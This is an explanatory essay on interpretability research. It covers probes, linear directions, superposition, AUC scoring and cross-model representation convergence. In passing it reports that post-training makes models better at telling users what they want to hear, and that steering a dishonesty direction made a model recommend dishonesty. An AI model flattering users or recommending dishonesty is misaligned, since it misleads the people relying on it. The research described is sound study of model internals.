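# Testing whether language models represent concepts clearly and correctly, and finding where they fail

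## What an internal representation is and how one can be judged

An internal representation in a language model is a pattern in the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The pattern stands for some property of the text or the world, such as that a word is plural, that a city is in France, or that an animal is a mammal. These patterns form during training rather than being programmed in, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and part of its appeal is practical. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. Race or gender could influence the recommendation even if the model's stated reasons seem unobjectionable, and examining the internal numbers might reveal that influence when the reasons don't.

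### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Take the words "A whale is a" and follow them through one.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This example treats each word as one token, so there are four. For each token, the model looks up a starting list of numbers called the embedding. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. In that model, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

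Each layer does two things. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the position of the final "a" can take in something about "whale". Then a small neural network, the feed-forward network, works on each position by itself. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the list it received, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in essence, as

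$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list at one position after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the layer's additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no computing of its own; it is the channel through which layers pass results to one another, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

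The model predicts the next word from the last position only, so any information that matters for the prediction has to reach that position by the last layer. The model then multiplies that position's final list of numbers by a large matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the model predicts well, "mammal" gets a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again.

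The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation. For four tokens in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, the residual stream alone yields 524,288 numbers. Researchers can record every one of them, and can change them mid-run to see how the output responds. But they lack an interpretation of the numbers, which, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts it, "don't add up to an explanation."

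Training determines how the model computes all this, and it has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge number of passages, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given. If the text is a liar's monologue, a good continuation contains lies. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, people rate alternative answers, and further training shifts the model toward the kind they rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this also makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. The word "Instruct" in a model's name usually means that it has had post-training. A finding about a base model's representations may not hold for the assistant built from it, so it matters which of them an experiment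 used.

### Directions and probes

If a model's activations had two entries instead of 4,096, each animal name would be a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose the average of all the points is at the centre, with dogs, cows and bats toward the lower right and trout, lizards and wasps toward the upper left. An arrow from upper left to lower right would then be a direction for "mammal". The further along the arrow a point lies, the more strongly the activation marks that animal as a mammal.

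A probe is a small classifier that finds such an arrow from labelled examples. It takes only the activations as input, not the text, and training it doesn't change the language model. The linear probe that Poulis and colleagues use multiplies each entry of the centred activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the weights are 2 and −1, a dog at the point (1, −1) gets 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. A trout at (−1, 1) gets −3, and σ(−3) is about 0.05. The weights give the direction of the arrow, and training adjusts them until the probabilities fit the labels.

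According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to predict image categories from the activations of two vision networks, and Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true.

A linear probe is limited to a weighted sum because a sufficiently elaborate decoder can extract nearly anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of the eye. The signals that leave the retina contain the information that one is looking at a cat, but extracting it takes a good deal of further processing. A linear probe tests whether the information is both present and in a form that a later stage could pick up in one simple step.

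A real activation carries many properties at once. In *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, Golechha and Dao (2024) write it as a weighted sum of many directions, possibly more than the activation has entries, which is called superposition. They also point to two ways to judge a direction. The first is to check how well it separates examples. A truth direction that they computed for Llama-2-7B-chat separated true from false test statements with 95% accuracy. The second is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations during a run. When they added a dishonesty direction at a single layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model recommended dishonesty on all 20 of their test questions, though 20 is a small sample. A direction may do well on one of these tests but not the other.

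### Crisp, correct, and reliable

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model and labels it "mammal". We call this direction a marker, and say it is on for a word when the activation lies far enough along it. A marker can be defective in several ways, which need different tests.

A marker for mammals might be on for dogs and whales, but also for fur coats and teddy bears. This marker is not *crisp*, because a crisp representation marks all cases of one concept and nothing else. Another marker might stay off for the coats and teddy bears but also miss whales. It is not *correct*, because it disagrees with the facts about the animals it is supposed to sort. A third might work in English but stay off when the same sentences are in French, so it fails *under a condition*. These invented markers behave as follows.

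| Marker | dog | whale | fur coat | trout | *chien* (French for dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one would like it | on | on | off | off | on |
| Not crisp | on | on | on | off | on |
| Not correct | on | off | off | off | on |
| Fails in French | on | on | off | off | off |

A test on dogs and trout in English cannot tell any of these apart.

Someone had to choose "mammal" as the concept for judging the markers in the table. The marker in the second row is a flawless representation of "mammal or furry thing", and the one in the third row may be a perfectly crisp representation of "mammal that lives on land". Baker and colleagues discuss the same puzzle with faces. People often see a face in an electric outlet. Suppose a face-responsive part of the brain reacts to outlets just as it does to faces. If representing something only means carrying information about it, that reaction is not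 an error, because the brain area represents "face or outlet". To call it an error, we have to say what the area is for, such as identifying other humans. A verdict of "not crisp" or "not correct" is therefore always relative to a concept that the researcher has named in advance, and it is fair to ask why the researcher chose that concept and not a neighbouring one.

Philosophers disagree about whether something must be able to be wrong to count as a representation. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information for its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last condition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The dispute matters less for finding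 faults than it may seem, since both sides accept that a representation can be wrong.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) learned linear maps from the activation for an item to the category above it, then checked which category each activation mapped to. For Llama 3.1 8B, "dolphin" mapped correctly to Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but one level up it mapped to fish. Yet the researchers had kept only items that the model classified correctly on a multiple-choice test. So either the model has a faulty internal category and gets the right answer in some other way, or the category is fine and the learned map reads it inaccurately. The dolphin example alone does not show which explanation is correct.

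In a fourth case, the marker is correctly on for whales, but the model still writes that the whale is a fish. The representation is right, but the answer depends on it too little or not at all. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits Burns and colleagues with showing that models can represent whether a statement is true while generating the wrong answer.

To find out whether a marker affects a model's behaviour, one has to intervene. Sakata and colleagues edited activations. At the word "Paris", for example, they subtracted the direction for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany" and checked whether the model now favoured Germany. On living things, the activations of Qwen3 14B pointed to the right category in 80% of cases, but the edits changed the model's preference as intended in only 12%. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. A low success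 rate for the edits does not prove that the model makes no use of the category. The edit may have been too weak, or another part of the model may hold the same information. Quanta Magazine reports that some models have several independent clusters of components that do exactly the same job. But the gap does show that one cannot conclude that a model uses a category just because the category can be read from its activations.

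### Why good answers do not settle the matter, and why there is seldom an answer key

Examining the internal marker might seem unnecessary if a model correctly classifies whales as mammals in every phrasing and language tested.

Many different mechanisms can produce the same finite set of right answers. A model might have one marker for mammals and use it every time. Another model might have learned that the words "whale" and "mammal" appear together, along with separate associations for dogs and for bats. The two models would give the same answers to every question asked so far, but different answers about an animal that few people have written about. Researchers have found models following different procedures for variations of a single task, in ways that Quanta Magazine describes as feeling arbitrary. Wrong answers don't prove that the representation is bad either, as the fourth case shows.

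A language model trained to predict the next word can still represent what is true. Some sceptics argue that it cannot, because it only predicts words, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for truth, yet humans track the truth in some areas. Determining whether a given model does so requires examining its internals.

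Judging a model's internal representation requires something to compare it with. Mammals are an easier case than most because zoologists have a list of them, but it is less obvious that the model ought to represent what is true of animals. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* declares the whale to be a fish, and a base model that continues his prose well should predict that he will call it one. For concepts such as honesty or harm, there is no list. Golechha and Dao note that the field also lacks a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the single property that a model is thought to represent as a unit. They point out that if any function of the input counts, everything is a feature, and that "human-interpretable" is hard to define.

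Probes for truth are also hard to judge, even though everyone can agree that Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a test set can include only settled, unambiguous claims, which rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and most other claims that we would like to know whether a model represents as true. Among the remaining claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, being accepted by the scientific community, or being believed by most Westerners, so a probe that detected any of these instead would still get a perfect score.

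We can partly test a representation of truth without an answer key by checking whether it is coherent. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the representation should classify exactly one of the two answers as true. It should also classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. This check is useful but weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe may also pass it.

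### Scoring a marker, and testing it away from home

Many experiments of this kind report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). One can compute it by counting. Suppose that a probe for truth scores eight statements of the form "a dog is a mammal". In this invented example, the four true statements, about a dog, a cow, a bat and a whale, score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The four false ones, about a penguin, a shark, a trout and a lizard, score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

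We can compute the AUC by pairing each true statement with each false one, which makes 16 pairs, and counting the pairs in which the true statement scores higher. The dog and cow statements each score higher than all four false statements. The bat statement scores higher than every false statement except the penguin one, and the whale statement scores higher than only the trout and lizard ones. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A tie would count as half a pair. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

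The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.81, but a rule that calls a statement true above 0.5 would then reject all eight statements. An AUC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

AUC doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a test set contains 100 mammals, two of which are whales, and a marker ranks both whales below every non-mammal and the other 98 mammals above every non-mammal. Its AUC is 0.98, which most readers would consider excellent even though the marker is wrong about every whale.

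The choice of test examples therefore matters a great deal. If they resemble the probe's training data, the test is in-distribution, and a high score may reflect a quirk that both sets share. Out-of-distribution tests use data unlike the training data, such as French sentences for a probe trained on English ones, or sea creatures for a probe trained on farm animals. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* prioritizes such transfer over in-distribution scores for this reason.

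Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from the fourth layer onward classified new statements of the same form almost perfectly. But on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUC of probes from layers 4 to 10 dropped to about 0. Those probes had learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain sentences but negatively in sentences with a "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

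When a probe fails such a test, the fault may still be the probe's. French is nothing strange to a model that trained on plenty of it, even if it is new to the probe. If the mammal probe fails on French, one can train a second probe on French activations. Should that one succeed, the model does register mammals in French, only along a different line. Should it fail too, the information may be missing, or it may sit in a form that no linear probe can find. (A probe can also succeed for bad reasons, and there are controls for that.)

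Researchers disagree about what these tests will eventually show. Some think models learn clear concepts, which lie along directions that researchers can find, read and adjust. Others think a model can give correct answers even when its representations are disorganised, with one concept split into separate pieces and unrelated concepts mixed together. A third group thinks current probes and interventions can't distinguish between these two cases.

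## The view that models learn clear concepts

Training should remove confused concepts that lead to bad predictions. A model that groups whales with fish will sometimes predict the wrong word, and each time, training adjusts the parameters to make that mistake less likely. A small model may lack the capacity for a better concept, but a large one has it. On this view, a model learns clear concepts once it is large enough and has trained for long enough. Many of them should be concepts that people already have, because the training text comes from the same world we live in.

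### A curve drawn from image models

In 2019 Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, most of them image classifiers. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), summarized Olah's views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him. The post includes a graph Olah liked to use, which plots how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is.

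The curve starts high because people can understand a linear regression by reading its coefficients. It then drops into the "valley of confused abstractions". Olah theorized that networks in the valley lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes that only roughly match those concepts. With more capacity, the curve rises again as abstractions become crisper, and it peaks around human-level performance. It then falls because the concepts, though still crisp, become alien, meaning that humans don't have them.

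When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would sit on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate, but hoped that humans could still understand its concepts with effort. He expected the abstractions on the downward slope to be extremely useful to anyone who masters them, but to take more and more work to master. Hubinger suspected that the curve declines only because human readers are limited, and that it might level off or keep rising for a reader assisted by AI.

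The evidence for the climb was that InceptionV1 had more interpretable concepts than AlexNet, a weaker image classifier. Olah gave a longer series of examples in a later online discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* He said that a network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, and very hard if it has one. Large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier than the network with one hidden layer, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. But he called these observations unsystematic, and said he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition" that people shouldn't take too seriously.

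Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, thought the evidence was weak. The better classifiers seem to use concepts close to ours, but nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a given neuron, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also argued that a concept can be clear and still be hard to find, which I think is the more important point for anyone testing a model. Humans have many concepts that are easy for humans to understand, but neuroscientists cannot recover them in detail from the brain's wiring.

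Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted in the same discussion that language models have a valley. He said that transformers with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". The person who started the discussion replied that one-layer transformers might be at the high point on the left of the graph, with every current model still in the valley. Both views fit the evidence they had, and only a large model that was easier to interpret than smaller ones would distinguish between them. Another commenter suggested changing the vertical axis to the *amount* of capability that we understand. We may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little, so this amount could still dip and rise.

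Olah also suggested that weaker models might look messy because they overfit their data, or that the pattern might be specific to vision. For language models, he thought the main cause was superposition, in which case the features could be perfectly clear and only look muddled. To see how, we first need a precise definition of "clear".

### Concepts as directions

The usual version of this view is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, like the mammal arrow. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that they often meant different things by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family".

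In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three of the meanings of "linear representation", using concepts such as male/female. In the first, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

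At the final layer, the mathematics ties these together. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the model's final activation after the text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the list of numbers by which the model scores the output word $y$. The probability of the next word is then

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

Suppose that one direction $\bar\gamma_W$ serves the concept male/female, so that for every pair of words that differ only in this respect,

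$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair but $\bar\gamma_W$ may not. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels everything the two have in common, which leaves

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma_W$$

The right-hand side has the form of a linear probe, so if the word pairs are parallel, a probe for the concept exists and the pairs give its weights.

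Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical, such as plurals and verb endings, and others were relations such as country and capital or a word and its translation. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than random word pairs did.

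They also tested the effect of adding the male-to-female vector to the model. Without it, the most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". As they added more of the vector, "queen" became the most likely, and at the highest setting "king" was no longer among the top five. In a related test, the vector raised "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the model's preference between "King" and "king". This is about as good as evidence for a crisp direction gets, because the vector changed gender without affecting a neighbouring concept, capitalisation.

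The concepts in this test are the easy ones, though, because the method needs pairs of single tokens that differ in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. Aligning better than random pairs is also a modest standard. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older system that gave each word one fixed vector, solved 75% of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to what?" on one test, but fewer than 30% on a broader one called BATS. Park and colleagues took 22 of their concepts from BATS, but they required the arrow only to point roughly the right way, not to land on the right word.

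Their claims about angles are weaker than their claims about directions. Training doesn't settle the angles. If we multiply every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse of its transpose, each probability stays exactly the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues therefore chose a measure of angle,

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

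in which $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors. The aim was that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, should come out perpendicular, and most of them nearly did. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". There a category becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a pyramid, and they checked this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. But *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that the right angles and the polytopes turn up almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are nearly perpendicular.

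The theory also covers only the last layer, while Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Nobody has explained the mismatch. People who hold this view like to cite one middle-layer result from their survey. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. The first probes did poorly because they tested for the wrong concept, although their low accuracy looked like a sign of a muddled representation.

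### How clear features can look messy

An activation with 4,096 entries can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model stores more features than that, as Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), some of their directions must overlap.

Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $d_i$ of length 1. The activation is the sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

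To read feature $j$, take the dot product of the activation with $d_j$. Since $d_j^\top d_j = 1$, this gives

$$d_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, d_i^\top d_j$$

The first term is the strength we wanted. The second is cross-talk, in which every other active feature adds its strength times its overlap with direction $j$. If all the directions are perpendicular, every overlap is zero and the reading is exact.

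Three features, A, B and C, can't all be perpendicular in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. The best arrangement spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

| Active at strength 1 | A reads | B reads | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
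| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A later layer that treats any reading above zero as "on" gets the first two rows right. In the last row, the three features cancel and the activation is zero, so the layer detects none of them. If the features have unequal strengths, errors can occur with only two present. For example, if A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.4, the reading for B is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and B appears absent.

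The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at a time. Suppose that each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the model can fit a third feature into a two-dimensional space with very little interference. Having more dimensions also helps a great deal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so a hundred active features, some raising a reading and some lowering it, change it by around 0.16 in total.

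Crisp features can look confused when a researcher inspects the activation one entry at a time. Suppose A stands for mammals, B for French text and C for legal contracts, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first entry goes up for mammals and down for both French text and contracts, so it looks like a confused concept. The confusion comes from looking along the axes instead of along the feature directions, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find automatically.

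Superposition answers Nanda's doubt, since large language models could be hard to interpret because they hold many clear features in little space. It also makes the view that models learn clear concepts harder to refute, because any messy activation can be attributed to superposition. That explanation is justified only if someone finds the directions and shows that they behave as the formula predicts. Even when each feature is clear on its own, cross-talk can cause mistakes on inputs that activate many overlapping features.

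### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

*Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a call for research projects, describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that neural networks will learn concepts very similar to human ones because those concepts divide up reality better than the alternatives. If the hypothesis holds, large language models should learn faithful models of human values, and translating between their concepts and ours should be manageable. If it fails, a whole class of approaches to AI alignment will fail too, which would be useful to know early.

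One source of evidence is whether models that differ in design and training form similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, much like Plato's ideal forms. Its most striking evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. A model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text have no training examples in common, so any similarity between their representations probably comes from the world that both the pictures and the text are about.

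The comparison used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model processes each image and the language model processes each caption. For each item, one then lists the 10 nearest other items according to each model and counts how many appear on both lists. If the two lists for a photograph of a whale share 3 items out of 10, that photograph scores 0.3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes as

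$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,\mathcal N_k^A(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^B(i)\,\right|$$

with $m$ items, $k$ neighbours each, and $\mathcal N_k^A(i)$ for the neighbours of item $i$ in model A. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 here. Huh and colleagues found that the score rises as language models get better at predicting text.

Critics objected to both the sample and the measure. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to a million and found that the trend weakened. This is likely because the nearest item to a whale in a small collection is any other sea creature, so models only need to agree on broad categories. A million items include many whales, so the models have to agree on which whales are alike.

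Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied a different kind of measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once. They showed that CKA scores rise with model size even when the models are unrelated. The expected score for two unrelated models grows with the number of entries per activation divided by the number of items, so wider models seem more alike. Depth also inflates the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model involves 768 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance.

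Their remedy was to shuffle the items so that images and captions no longer match, and then repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show how high a score chance alone produces. With $\tau$ as the level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was, and afterwards 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So the models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but there is little sign that they agree on the overall layout or even on distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a weaker version of the Platonic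 one, not a refutation. (Huh and colleagues had themselves seen only "a very weak trend" with CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.)

The hypothesis has had some support since. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer language models as long as the captions are clean and informative, although a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same kind do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to find, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation approximately lines up a language model's vectors with a vision model's. When the researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and inserted it into one part of an image inside a vision-language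 model, that model reported the corresponding object there. Because a rotation preserves distances, this is a stronger kind of agreement than Gröger and colleagues found, but it concerns how models act on their representations, not where they place their inputs.

Agreement between models supports only part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two models may both place whales next to sharks because photographs and captions of both often include the sea. The models would then agree on a grouping that is zoologically wrong. A neighbour score also doesn't measure whether either model has a marker that is active for all mammals and nothing else.

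### Whether concepts get clearer with size

Olah's curve predicts that concepts become clearer as models approach human level, and researchers can test a small part of it within a single family of models. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concept Component Analysis* with Pythia, a set of open language models of different sizes. They had proved that, under certain assumptions, an activation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind the text. One assumption is that the text leaves hardly any doubt about those concepts, so they checked how much doubt remains.

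They took the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used and trained a linear probe for each on 70% of the words. On the remaining words, they computed the entropy of the probe's answers. For a probe that gives probability $p$ to one of two options, this is

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has 0. A probe that assigns 95% probability to one of two answers has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, and one that assigns 98% has about 0.14. Probes on the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia typically had 0.1 to 0.3 bits of entropy, and somewhat more for a few harder concepts. Probes on the versions with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters mostly had less than 0.15 bits.

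The result fits the rising part of the curve, but entropy measures a probe's confidence, not whether it is correct. A probe that confidently labeled every plural as singular would also score close to 0 bits. Larger Pythia models also have wider activations, which give a probe more weights to separate a short list of words. Training the probes on shuffled labels would show how much of the drop comes from width alone. The 27 concepts are again mostly word forms, which even the smallest model handles fairly well.

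Whether larger models represent information more clearly may also depend on the kind of information. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) examined Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found that larger ones separate information about context, such as which words came just before, more cleanly, but separate information about the identity of the current token less cleanly. That could be a sensible use of limited space, since good predictions depend on context, but it means that clarity does not increase with model size for every concept.

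### Concepts with a shape

Some concepts would fit badly on a line. If the days of the week lay along one direction, starting with Monday, then Sunday and Monday would be far apart even though they are consecutive days. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found the days and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Other researchers found spirals for the numbers in two-digit additions and for the periodic table.

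In an idealised version of the week, day $t$ sits at the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/7),\ \sin(2\pi t/7)\big)$$

with Monday as day 0. Moving forward three days means turning by three-sevenths of a circle, whatever day one starts from. No single steering vector can do that. The vector that leads from Monday to Thursday, added again at Thursday, should lead to Sunday. Instead it ends up almost three times as far from the centre as any day of the week.

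A linear probe would not reveal the problem. A probe that points from the centre toward Monday reads 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. The fact that a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept does not guarantee that a consistent direction leads from one value to another, so *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) treats these as separate claims.

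Recent work extends the idea to manifolds, which are curved lines or surfaces inside the larger space. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied how Llama 3.1 8B follows the emotions in short stories. The researchers asked the model to rate six emotions from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Separately, they recorded the activation at the end of each sentence without asking the model anything, and fitted a manifold to these recordings. The emotions lay on a curved structure that resembled a standard psychological chart, which arranges emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are. As a story went on, the activations traced a path along this structure. The picture that shows the resemblance was made with UMAP, which flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances, so it is better evidence for which emotions are neighbours than for the exact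 shape.

The definition of "crisp" also applies to shapes, with some changes. Mentions of the day Friday should be near the same point on the circle, whether they appear in a diary or a train timetable, in French or English. The character Friday in *Robinson Crusoe* should not be there. Position on the circle should depend only on the day, so a cheerful sentence about Friday and a gloomy one should have the same position. If the model uses the circle, rotating an activation by one-seventh of a full turn should make the model answer with the next day.

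### What would count against it

A circle of weekdays refutes the claim that models represent *every* feature as a direction. It does not refute the claim that they represent *some* features that way, and Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of those meant. They propose that anyone who makes such a claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the test data, along with the error that would still count as success. In their notation, the model represents a feature $y$ linearly if some weights $W$ and $b$ achieve

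$$\mathbb E\big[\ell\,(W h + b,\ y)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one input and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Whether the model *uses* the feature is a separate claim, which needs an intervention.

This discipline matters more if concepts can be shapes, because some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points. The claim that a concept lies on a manifold can be tested only if someone predicts where a new point will fall. One could fit the circle for the week to six days and predict the position of the seventh, or fit it to diary entries and test it on timetables. If the prediction fails in a model that answers questions about timetables correctly, either the shape is wrong or the model has no single representation of the week. Repeated failures across concepts, with several shapes tried for each, would be strong evidence against the view, as would larger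 models doing worse on these tests than smaller ones.

Lee and colleagues describe work by Hernandez and colleagues on linear maps from the activation for one thing to the activation for a related thing. Such a map worked well from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their chief executives, even though the model had learned both relations well. Merullo and colleagues later found that linear maps tend to appear only when the two names often occur together in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's concepts follow the structure of the world, because running a company is just as definite a relation as being a capital. Someone who holds the view could reply that the relation between companies and chief executives has a curved form that nobody has fitted yet. To support that reply, they would have to propose the form and use it to find the chief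 executives of companies left out of the fit.

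## The view that correct answers can rest on disorganised representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption behind the case for clear concepts, that better predictions require better concepts. The paper calls this assumption representational optimism. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights only to reduce the errors in its output. An orderly network and a messy one with the same output have the same errors, so those errors can't steer training towards the orderly one. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training usually produces a messy network.

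They describe two kinds of disorganisation. A concept is *fractured* if the network stores it as several unconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. A model might have one procedure for adding numbers in physics problems and another for adding them in calculus problems, so that more training on calculus improves only the second. Concepts are *entangled* if they should be independent but change together, as when changing a person's hair in a generated image also alters the trees behind them. Bad code can have both faults, as when someone has pasted the same function into several files and a fix to one feature breaks another. The opposite, which they call a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each concept and keeps the mechanisms separate.

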